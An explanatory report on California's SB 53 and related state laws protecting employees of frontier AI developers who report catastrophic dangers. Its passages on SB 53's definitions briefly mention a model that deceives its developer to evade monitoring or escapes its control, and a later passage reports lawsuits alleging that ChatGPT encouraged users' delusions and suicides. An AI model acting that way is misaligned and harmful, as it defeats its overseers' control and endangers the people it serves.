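# Whistleblower protections for AI developer employees in US state law, and the objection that they invite subjective complaints

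## Why employees of AI developers sought legal protection

Whistleblower laws forbid an organisation to punish someone for reporting wrongdoing or danger inside it to a person able to act on the report. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which gives this protection to certain employees of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Most state whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, but SB 53 also covers some reports of catastrophic danger where the company has broken no law. Business groups object that a test based on catastrophic danger is inherently subjective and leaves companies unsure what it covers. Advocates for whistleblowers also complain that it is vague, since an employee has to guess in advance whether the protection applies. Legislators accepted a test so open to dispute because of gaps that people inside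 AI companies found in the older law in 2024.

### What a retaliation claim consists of

Most American employees work "at will". Every state except Montana allows an employer to end the employment at any time and for any reason that is not illegal, according to the US government's *Termination guidance for employers*. Section 2922 of California's Labor Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, allows either party to end a job of no specified term by notifying the other. By default, a manager who dislikes a safety researcher's memos can dismiss the researcher for writing them.

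Whistleblower law forbids employers to retaliate, that is, to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish an employee for making a report that the law protects. An employer can still dismiss a whistleblower for poor work or to save money. An employee who suffers retaliation has a legal claim that an ordinary at-will employee does not have.

To win, an employee must first show that they made a protected disclosure, meaning a report for which the law forbids retaliation. Whether a report qualifies depends on what it was about, who received it and how good the employee's grounds were. There must also be a link between the report and the punishment. Employers seldom write down that they are dismissing someone for speaking up, so much depends on who has to prove what. California's rule favours employees. Under section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, as published by FindLaw, the employee must show that the report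 was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the punishment. The employer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate and independent reasons. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* in January 2022 that courts must use this test instead of an older federal one. *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*, a guide for employers by the law firm Seyfarth, describes the result as harder for employers to defend against.

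An employee who wins the case may get the job back with lost wages. Section 1102.5, the state's main whistleblower provision, adds a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, payable to the employee, and lets the court award attorney's fees.

A dispute at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows how these steps can matter. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and not because of her objections. Sayidali and her co-authors, who write as advocates for whistleblowers, stress how hard it is to prove retaliation in such a case. That is true, although California's burden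 of proof eases the difficulty somewhat. But it helps only an employee who has cleared the first step, and an objection to a risky product is not automatically a protected disclosure.

### Reports of lawbreaking and reports of danger

Whether a report is protected depends above all on its subject, which American statutes define in two main ways. A violation trigger covers reports of breaches of law, while a danger trigger covers reports of serious danger even if no law has been broken. Some statutes contain both.

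Section 1102.5 protects employees who report violations of the law, and it applies to public and private employers across industries. Under the text reproduced by FindLaw, an employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the report reveals a breach of a state or federal statute, or of a regulation at any level of government, so an employee who is mistaken about the law can still have a claim. The report may go to a government agency, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Employees are protected even if reporting problems is part of their job, which is important for people who test models for hazards. Employers are also liable if they punish someone because they believe that person will make a report, or if they punish an employee for refusing to take part in an illegal act.

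The section also does not include newspapers or the general public among its listed recipients, and it does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches trade secret confidentiality. It covers employees but not independent contractors. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, describes this as a serious limit because AI companies often hire contractors to probe their models for dangerous behaviour. Even when the matter is grave, the employee must be able to point to a law that the employer may be breaking.

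For a frontier AI model that last condition can be impossible to meet. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written before SB 53 passed, gives an example. A company's internal tests show that its model, with a little manipulation of its safeguards, will give extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government. Making a biological weapon is a crime, but the company has not made one. In 2024 a company could release a new AI model in the United States without anyone's approval and had no statutory safety standard to meet, whereas selling a new drug without approval was an offence. Unless the release broke some other rule, the employee's report would disclose no violation and section 1102.5 would not apply.

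California's general law protects employees who report dangers in their own workplace. *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, a model workplace notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, includes reports of unsafe conditions "in the employee's employment or place of employment". This protects an engineer who reports that a faulty cooling system could injure staff in the server room. It does not cover a report that the model running on those servers could injure people elsewhere, though that report might be protected on other grounds.

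How wide the gap was in practice is debatable. Companies are subject to many laws, and a resourceful lawyer can often find one that a reckless decision may have broken. Courts in many states also let employees sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, which NCSL, the association of state legislatures, calls the most widely recognised common-law exception to at-will employment. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the labour-law blog OnLabor, thinks that an employee dismissed for disclosing a serious AI risk might win such a case. But as LawAI observe, even an employee with a lawyer can rarely predict how a court will apply the doctrine to new facts, and a whistleblower needs to know whether they are protected before making the report.

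Federal law did not fill the gap, because the United States has no general whistleblower statute for private-sector workers. Congress has legislated industry by industry and subject by subject. Separate statutes cover railroad workers and food workers, while the Occupational Safety and Health Act protects employees across industries, but only for complaints about safety at work. In finance, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, Congress legislated after disasters, passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the collapse of Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 crisis. No comparable federal law existed for AI, though bills to create one were before Congress in August 2026.

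Federal law already had danger triggers. Some of the industry statutes protect reports of hazardous conditions that breach no rule, and the Whistleblower Protection Act protects disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. But that Act covers only federal employees, so a scientist who warned of a dangerous AI model could rely on it at a government laboratory but not at a private company. A few states, including Illinois and New York, have a danger trigger in their general whistleblower laws, but California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, had none.

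Trade secret law makes the problem worse, because almost anything an employee could say about a model's hidden capabilities is commercially valuable and confidential. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or an attorney, but only "for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". An employee who reported a danger that broke no law therefore risked being sued over the disclosure as well as fired.

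### OpenAI's exit agreements

These gaps drew little public attention until May 2024, when the news site Vox published the terms that OpenAI put to departing staff. According to the Vox report, quoted in Willison (2024), the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, meaning the equity they had already earned as part of their pay. This was likely worth millions of dollars.

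Daniel Kokotajlo declined and was ready to lose his vested equity, which he said was worth roughly $1.7 million and was most of what he owned, according to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecasts of AI progress. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

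Others signed. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, wrote that he had done so "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", in a statement quoted by The Decoder. OpenAI's defence was that it had never taken anyone's equity away. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said this publicly and added that he had not known of the provision and was embarrassed by it, in remarks collected in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Documents later leaked to Vox showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took them to suggest that he did know, although his signature does not prove that he read every clause. Whether or not Altman knew, the threat was enough to make Hilton sign, and OpenAI never had to carry it out.

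On 23 May, within a week of the first report, OpenAI promised in a message to former employees not to cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) confirmed that the company was releasing most past employees from the clauses. A CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles noted one exception, for agreements in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. OpenAI also said it would drop the clause from its standard exit paperwork.

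Publicity brought about the reversal, and whistleblower law had little to do with it. Kokotajlo had resigned, so there was no dismissal to contest. He wanted to be free to criticise in public, but section 1102.5 protects reports to managers and to the government. Much of what troubled him was conduct that he thought reckless but could not necessarily call illegal. The section does forbid employers to adopt policies that prevent employees from reporting violations to the authorities, so it gave employees some basis for challenging an agreement that purported to block such a report, but no help if they wanted to speak about a lawful risk. LawAI add that the law that had allowed these contracts was unchanged after the apology, so another company could write similar terms the next day, and that even an unenforceable clause can frighten people into silence.

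Lawyers for some of the OpenAI employees wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, arguing that the agreements broke its rule against contracts that stop people from reporting securities violations. People worried about the safety of AI models were relying on investor-protection law because it had a rule they could use.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

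On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to TIME, eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Hilton signed it. Six people signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

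The signatories argued that AI companies hold much private information about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to share it with governments. Until that changed, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Confidentiality agreements hindered these employees, and the law gave them limited protection. "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", the signatories wrote, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

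They addressed their requests to the companies and not to legislators, and asked for four commitments:

- to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other economic benefits;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation;
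- to support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request is the most far-reaching, though the signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. It still went well beyond what American whistleblower statutes usually offer, and legislators have reasons to hesitate. LawAI warn that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the right employee, and could give dangerous technical details to people who would misuse them.

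OpenAI replied that it already had ways for employees to express concerns, including an anonymous hotline. But employees who use a company hotline take their concern to the organisation that may be failing to deal with it, a weakness the signatories had named. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who represented the group without charge, said in an interview for the same New York Times report that whistleblower protection typically applied to reports of illegal activity, and that employees of AI companies also needed to be able to talk about risks and potential harms.

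The letter's thirteen signatories are a small part of the industry's workforce, and the letter describes no specific concealed danger that an employee had tried and failed to report. It is good evidence that some insiders felt unable to speak, but weaker evidence of how much there was to report. Gantt cites an anonymous survey from the same year in which many employees of other leading laboratories, including Anthropic and Meta, also expressed concern about their employers' approach.

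### What the states have since enacted

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, followed by frontier AI laws in New York in December 2025 and Illinois in 2026. All three place safety duties on developers. SB 53, as published in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

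Such duties change the legal position of employees even without a new whistleblower clause. LawAI explains that because these duties are binding law, any employee in California who has reasonable cause to believe that a developer has breached one can report it under section 1102.5, which already protected reports of legal violations. At the largest developers, an employee can now report as a breach of statute what in 2024 would only have been a failure to follow the company's own safety policy.

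The biological-weapon example is still possible under SB 53, though in a narrower form. The law largely lets each developer set the thresholds and precautions in its framework. A developer could follow its framework fully, report truthfully on its tests, and still release a model that one of its engineers has good reason to think could help kill thousands of people. That engineer would have no breach to report. The legislature added a danger trigger for such cases, which protects reports of danger even when there is no breach.

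## What California's law protects and how it was narrowed

California's protection for employees who report dangers is in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, a new chapter that took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which added the chapter, gives employees of frontier developers two levels of protection.

Any employee may report a breach of SB 53 under section 1102.5, and section 1107.1 confirms that this includes employees the new chapter doesn't cover. Only a "covered employee" may report a danger that involves no breach of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". The danger must result from a catastrophic risk, which is roughly a risk that one incident of a listed kind will cause more than 50 deaths or serious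 injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

Suppose two people see the test results in the biological-weapon example, where the company breaks no rule. One ran the tests, and the other maintains the billing software and came across the results in a shared folder. SB 53 forbids the company to punish the tester for taking the results to the Attorney General. The billing engineer has no such protection, although his evidence is identical. If the company had published a false account of the tests, both would be protected in reporting it.

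The first level is less useful to employees of smaller frontier developers. These companies have no framework to comply with and must publish only a basic report on each new model, so their staff have fewer possible violations to report and depend more on the danger trigger.

The whistleblower chapter covers more models than the rest of the act. The publishing duties mostly concern frontier models, which are trained with more than 10^26 operations. The whistleblower chapter, which is in the Labor Code, defines catastrophic risk in terms of any foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model of any size. A covered employee could therefore report a danger from one of the company's smaller models.

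### Who counts as a covered employee

The definition is a single line. It covers anyone on the staff whose job is "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of a critical safety incident, a term that includes four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and harm results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
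- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

LawAI shows that this line can be read narrowly or broadly. The narrow reading covers the safety team, or only those members of it who work on catastrophic risk. The broad reading could cover a substantial share of the company, because anyone who works on information security is in some sense addressing the risk that an outsider steals the weights. The wording supports that argument. The Labor Code's version of the first incident includes theft that causes only a loss of property, whereas the version that governs companies' own incident reports requires death or injury. LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but expects that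 a court may have to decide.

The act directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours the broad reading. It also requires a frontier developer to notify covered employees of their rights, either with a permanent notice in the workplace or with a yearly written notice that each employee acknowledges. A company that chooses the yearly notice has to decide who should receive it, and an employee who received one would have good evidence of being covered. If the company posts a workplace notice instead, it does not have to make that decision, and employees may learn whether they are covered only in litigation.

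An employee may be sure that a danger is catastrophic and still not know whether her job entitles her to report it. Business groups complain about a different uncertainty, which comes from the terms that describe the danger.

### Where a report may go

The chapter protects a covered employee's disclosure to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee can go to the government without telling the company first. The chapter does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public, even when the danger is imminent.

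Some of the recipients are poorly defined. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* questions whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority", and LawAI shares the doubt. Tech Policy Press also finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or that of the United States. That worry seems weaker, since the act lists federal authorities separately and lets covered employees use a hotline run by California's Attorney General. A more practical problem is that the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports, is not a listed recipient for danger reports. An employee could report a violation to that office under section 1102.5, but would lose protection by going there with a danger that breaks no law.

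LawAI also criticise the outside channels for not requiring anonymity or confidentiality. The hotline is a partial exception, because existing law, as summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), requires the state to keep the caller's and employer's identities confidential during its initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. The Attorney General may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

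### Contracts that prevent disclosure

Section 1102.5 bans policies that block reports, and SB 53 adds a ban on contracts that do so. A frontier developer may not enter into or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report under the new chapter. It also may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1102.5.

An exit agreement like OpenAI's would now be unlawful to the extent that it stopped a covered employee from going to the Attorney General, and threatening to cancel her vested equity would presumably count as stopping her. But the ban covers only disclosures that the law protects. The chapter does not prevent a company from asking a departing researcher to promise never to criticise it in public, a promise Daniel Kokotajlo refused to make. It also does not expressly cover people who have already left.

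### The anonymous internal channel

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report a danger or a breach of the act. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding anyone the report accuses.

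The internal reporting channel is the most concrete part of the chapter. In 2024 OpenAI could answer the "Right to Warn" letter by pointing to a hotline whose workings it controlled. Under the act, the board receives the reports every quarter, so it cannot easily claim later that it was not told. But the act does not explain what makes a process reasonable. LawAI points out that a company could put the channel under its own lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or under an executive who might be the subject of a report. The act also does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify a report's author. If the company opens the channel only to covered employees, as the act allows, there may be few people who could have written the report.

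An employee needs only good faith, meaning sincere belief, to use the channel, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI notes that someone who reports an honest but poorly grounded fear has used the channel properly, yet has no claim under the new chapter if the company identifies and punishes her.

### Proving retaliation

Section 1107.1 repeats the burden of proof that California already applied under section 1102.6. If a safety researcher reports a danger to the Attorney General, loses her job in a round of layoffs six weeks later, and sues, the case proceeds in three steps.

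1. She must show that she made a protected disclosure: that she was a covered employee, that she had reasonable cause for her belief, and that she took it to a listed recipient.
2. She must show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that the report was a contributing factor in her dismissal. It need not be the main reason. A manager's angry message about the report, or the timing, could be enough.
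3. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A list of redundant posts that it drew up before her report would help.

The third step is hard for employers because "clear and convincing" evidence must show a high probability. If the court thought it 60 per cent likely that the company would have dismissed a researcher anyway, she would still win. But the unclear terms apply at the first step, so a researcher with overwhelming evidence of retaliation loses her claim under the danger trigger if the court decides that her job did not make her a covered employee.

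She can also ask for an injunction before trial. The court should grant temporary relief if it has reasonable cause to believe the company violated the section, and it must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. If her colleagues are watching what happens to her, an early order may matter more to her than damages several years later. The company may still discipline her for conduct unrelated to the claim.

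### What retaliation costs the company

SB 53 allows the Attorney General to seek up to $1 million for each violation from a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. These penalties do not cover retaliation, for which LawAI put the maximum penalty at $10,000 under section 1102.5. That is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, the minimum for a large frontier developer.

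The $10,000 penalty may not be available in every case. It comes from section 1102.5, which protects reports of lawbreaking, and the new chapter has no penalty of its own. An employer could argue that punishing someone for reporting a danger that breaks no law violates only the new chapter, so the penalty does not apply.

The comparison with the $1 million cap somewhat exaggerates the weakness, though. An employer risks more from the employee's own lawsuit, in which LawAI expects damages to be available and the court can award her attorney's fees. A researcher who lost equity on the scale of Kokotajlo's through an unlawful dismissal could claim far more than either penalty, if she was willing and could afford to sue.

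### From SB 1047 to the first draft of SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to the Legislature's digest, SB 1047 would have protected employees who reported a model they had reasonable cause to believe posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Newsom said he objected to the bill because it regulated models by their size and cost without regard to how people used them.

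| Text | Who could report a danger | What they could report | To whom outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Employees of the developer and of its contractors | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner |
| SB 53, March 2025 | All employees | "Critical risk": more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Attorney General or federal authorities |
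| SB 53, July 2025 | All employees, with limited rights for outside safety firms | "Catastrophic risk", same figures | Attorney General or a federal authority |
| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | Covered employees only | Specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Attorney General or a federal authority |

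The March 2025 draft contained little besides whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster. It replaced "unreasonable" risk with "foreseeable and material" risk and added numerical thresholds for the harm. These changes made the standard more certain, at least about the size of the harm, since people can disagree indefinitely about what is unreasonable, but they also excluded smaller disasters. The draft already included the burden of proof and the anonymous channel that are now law. When the Senate Judiciary Committee considered it in April, no opponent had written in time for the hearing. Organised opposition appears in the record only after the bill was expanded.

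### What the Working Group advised

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to propose a new approach. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025. It notes that existing whistleblower laws focus on violations of law, but that a company may break no law when it releases a model in breach of its own safety policy and creates a clear risk. It suggests that policymakers "may consider" protecting reports on a wider range of activities and could draw on the idea of "good faith" reporting used in fields such as cybersecurity.

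The legislature followed the first half of this advice in two ways. It kept the danger trigger, which Wiener had proposed before the report appeared, and it made a large developer's failure to follow its own framework a violation of the statute. The second half had less effect, because good faith is enough only for using the internal channel, and it was already enough for that in the March draft.

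### The July expansion

In July Wiener rebuilt the bill around the report and expanded the whistleblower provisions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July, says employees could now report any breach of the new transparency rules, whereas the March draft had covered only false or misleading statements about managing critical risk. The new text also banned restrictive contracts as well as policies, and added supervisors to the people employees could report to. The last two changes also removed doubts, such as whether an employee could report to her own manager.

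Under the July text, developers also could not stop the outside firms they hired to assess or manage catastrophic risk, or those firms' staff, from reporting to the authorities. This was less protection than employees received, because the clause did not ban retaliation. A developer could apparently have ended a firm's contract in response to a report.

The test for who counted as a developer also changed. In March it required that the computing power used to train a model cost at least $100 million, and in July it required that the training use more than 10^26 operations. The Working Group had thought computing power was easier to compare between companies than money. The change probably made it clearer which employers the law bound, though outsiders still cannot easily check either number.

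### The September narrowing

Most of the cuts came between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final votes, according to a December 2025 investigation by the San Francisco Public Press. Their effects on certainty varied.

Limiting protection to covered employees left fewer workers protected and made it harder for workers to know whether they qualify. Under the July text, a worker needed to know only that she was an employee, which is usually obvious, but now she has to know whether she is "responsible" for a certain class of risk. LawAI sees one advantage in the limit, which is that the workers still protected are those best placed to judge the danger, so their reports should be better informed. The limit also affects who can receive internal reports. An employee who reports a danger internally to someone other than a superior must now choose a colleague who is also a covered employee,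 while the July text accepted any employee with the authority to investigate.

Legislators also removed protection for contractors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in its second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, that this leaves out third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses. The change made the law a little more certain, because it removed the question of which outsiders were close enough to the risk to qualify, but it was a large loss of protection in an industry that hires outsiders to look for these dangers. Some doubt remains about who is covered, since LawAI think a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee.

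The condition of a "specific and substantial danger" was new as well. The July version required only that the company's activities pose a catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025), sent to the Working Group in April, had cited almost the same phrase in federal law and an Illinois statute as a model for protecting reports of risk. Borrowing established wording can add certainty, because courts can consult earlier decisions. But in those statutes the phrase is the whole test of danger, while California added it to a test that already required the prospect of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so an employee now has to satisfy both.

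The combination also seems to exclude some harms that the definition of catastrophic risk covers. A cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of data without endangering anyone could count as a catastrophic risk, but it is hard to call it a danger to public health or safety. On balance, this amendment reduced coverage and did little to make the law clearer. Within days, business groups attacked the phrase as inherently subjective.

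One amendment to the definition, however, widened coverage by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50, without making the test more or less exact. Other amendments narrowed the definition. For instance, the harm must now come from a single incident, whereas the July text also covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct".

The law can protect a covered employee who warns of a danger before any harm occurs, even if the prediction proves wrong, because the danger trigger covers foreseeable risks and depends on whether the employee's belief was reasonable. The Public Press is therefore too pessimistic when it reports that employees now have protection only if harm has already occurred or they correctly predict a catastrophe. Three of the four critical safety incidents do require actual harm, but the list of incidents defines who is a covered employee and what the company must report,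 not what the employee may report. When the paper asked Wiener whether the law protected warnings made before any harm, he said he thought it covered "before or after", which is closer to the text.

It is only partly known who asked for the cuts. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved, though a spokesman confirmed that the senator had held talks with the trade group TechNet and that Anthropic had given technical assistance. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, said that companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity, and that if too many people had these protections, the number who might use them unfairly "goes really high". On this account, the restriction was meant to limit abuse by limiting who could report, but it does not make the remaining employees' reports easier to judge.

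Some supporters of the early drafts regretted the narrowing, including The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers in the technology industry. The trade associations told the Assembly committee that the bill's terms were subjective, but not every company the law would cover agreed. Anthropic endorsed the narrowed bill and listed "clear whistleblower protections" among its merits in a letter to the same committee.

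### The law in its first year

The California Legislature's *Labor Code § 1107* (2025) still had its original text in June 2026. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, argued in November 2025 that the state could make up for much of the law's weakness by interpreting it well, but SB 53 gives state agencies few formal means of doing so. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027. This duty does not extend to "covered employee" or "catastrophic risk", and no agency has the power to define either term by regulation. The Attorney General could publish an opinion on who is covered, but a court would not have to follow it.

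Newsom's initiatives in the autumn of 2026 concerned outside inspection of AI companies. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, records that he had just signed a law on certifying independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the recommendations that followed on 18 November include mandatory independent testing, wider incident reporting and a power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. Mandatory testing would give the state information without relying on employees to come forward. It would also increase the number of outside testers, whom SB 53 does not protect if they report a danger.

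The law's thresholds are numerical, but it is still not entirely clear which companies meet them. In January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. That count is probably out of date, and it may have been too low at the time. Google's revenue is far above $500 million, so LawAI must have left it out because it lacked public evidence of how much computing power Google had used. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as examples of developers governed by SB 53 and similar laws. In its letter to the Assembly committee, Anthropic also treated itself as a company the bill would govern.

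SB 53 does not create an official register of the companies it covers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement the law, still listed which companies should be subject to it among the choices facing California in November. An employee of a company near the computing threshold may therefore be unsure whether her employer is a frontier developer, which she has to settle before asking whether she is a covered employee. AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would reduce that doubt for the leading companies. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, it would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present figure, and strengthen enforcement.

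From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The annual report need not include concerns that employees raised only inside their companies, or violations that other staff reported under section 1102.5.

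## What counts as a catastrophic risk

A covered employee who wants to report a danger that breaks no law has to decide whether it meets SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. For example, an evaluator at a large frontier developer might be testing whether a model due for release in two weeks helps people make biological weapons. In her latest test, volunteers with biology degrees planned how to produce a dangerous agent. Those who used the model did far better than those who used a search engine, although their plans contained mistakes that a specialist would have caught. She concludes that the model gives expert-level help. Her manager concludes from the same results that the model is below the threshold in the company's framework, because an expert would not have made those mistakes.

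Nobody has broken a rule, because the company ran the tests its framework promised and will publish an accurate summary with the manager's conclusion. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances. An honest, defensible reading of ambiguous results is therefore lawful even if it proves wrong. If the evaluator goes to the Attorney General, she has to rely on the law's protection for reports of danger rather than reports of violations.

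### What the model must do

The definition covers harm from an incident in which a foundation model does one of three things:

- it gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
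- it evades the control of its developer or user.

As LawAI points out, this excludes any cyberattack that a human directs, however large. If a criminal gang used a model to shut down hospitals and chose each target itself, the attack would fall outside the definition, but the same attack by an unsupervised model could fall inside it. For weapons, by contrast, the model only has to assist. The evaluator's worry therefore falls into a listed category, but a colleague with equally alarming results about help for human hackers may have nothing to report under the danger trigger.

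Logs show whether a model left its test environment, and scores show what the volunteers achieved. But the act does not specify whether "expert-level" means the level of a doctoral student or of a weapons scientist, or how much supervision makes oversight "meaningful". Murder and theft also require a particular state of mind, and the act does not explain how a court should apply that requirement to software.

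The legal definition of catastrophic risk does not mention the company's own threshold, so a model could fall below that threshold and still pose a catastrophic risk in law. The company would still offer the threshold as evidence that the model poses no such risk.

### How large the harm must be

The thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in property damage are the most exact part of the definition. Deaths and serious injuries count together, though the act does not define "serious injury", so an incident that kills 40 people and seriously injures 11 others is large enough. The act does not add casualties and property damage together, so an incident that kills 40 people and does $900 million of damage meets neither threshold. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

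LawAI calls the threshold of more than 50 deaths unprecedented and objects that a risk of 49 deaths is apparently not bad enough to report to the government. Some other states protect reports of much smaller dangers. Tech Policy Press calls the threshold arbitrary, though any number would be somewhat arbitrary. The exact figure also matters less before an accident, when an evaluator cannot tell whether it would kill 49 people or 51, than after one, when investigators can count the dead. An accident that would most likely kill 40 people may have a fair chance of killing 60, in which case it also poses a risk of more than 50 deaths. In the evaluator's case, the size of the harm is easy to judge, since a successful biological attack could kill thousands.

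The requirement that the harm come from a "single incident" probably excludes more. LawAI give the example of a model that threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times. OpenAI already faces several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to delusions, suicides or violent crimes among its users (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Even if the plaintiffs are right and such deaths eventually numbered in the hundreds, each would normally be a separate incident. Encouraging a delusion is also not on the list of conduct. The act does not define "single incident", but an epidemic that began with one release of a pathogen would presumably count as one, even if people died over many months.

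### How likely the harm must be

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the act does not attach a probability to either word. An analysis for a California Assembly committee described catastrophic risks by their severity alone.

One danger might have a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 5,000 people, while another has a 1-in-10 chance of killing 40 people and seriously injuring nobody else. Multiplying each danger's probability by the number of people it would kill gives its expected deaths, the average number of deaths if the same situation arose many times.

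| Chance of the incident | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Severe enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 1 in 10 | 40 | 4 | No |

The smaller disaster fails the severity test but has eight times as many expected deaths as the larger one, which passes. Their expected deaths would be equal if the larger disaster's probability rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,250.

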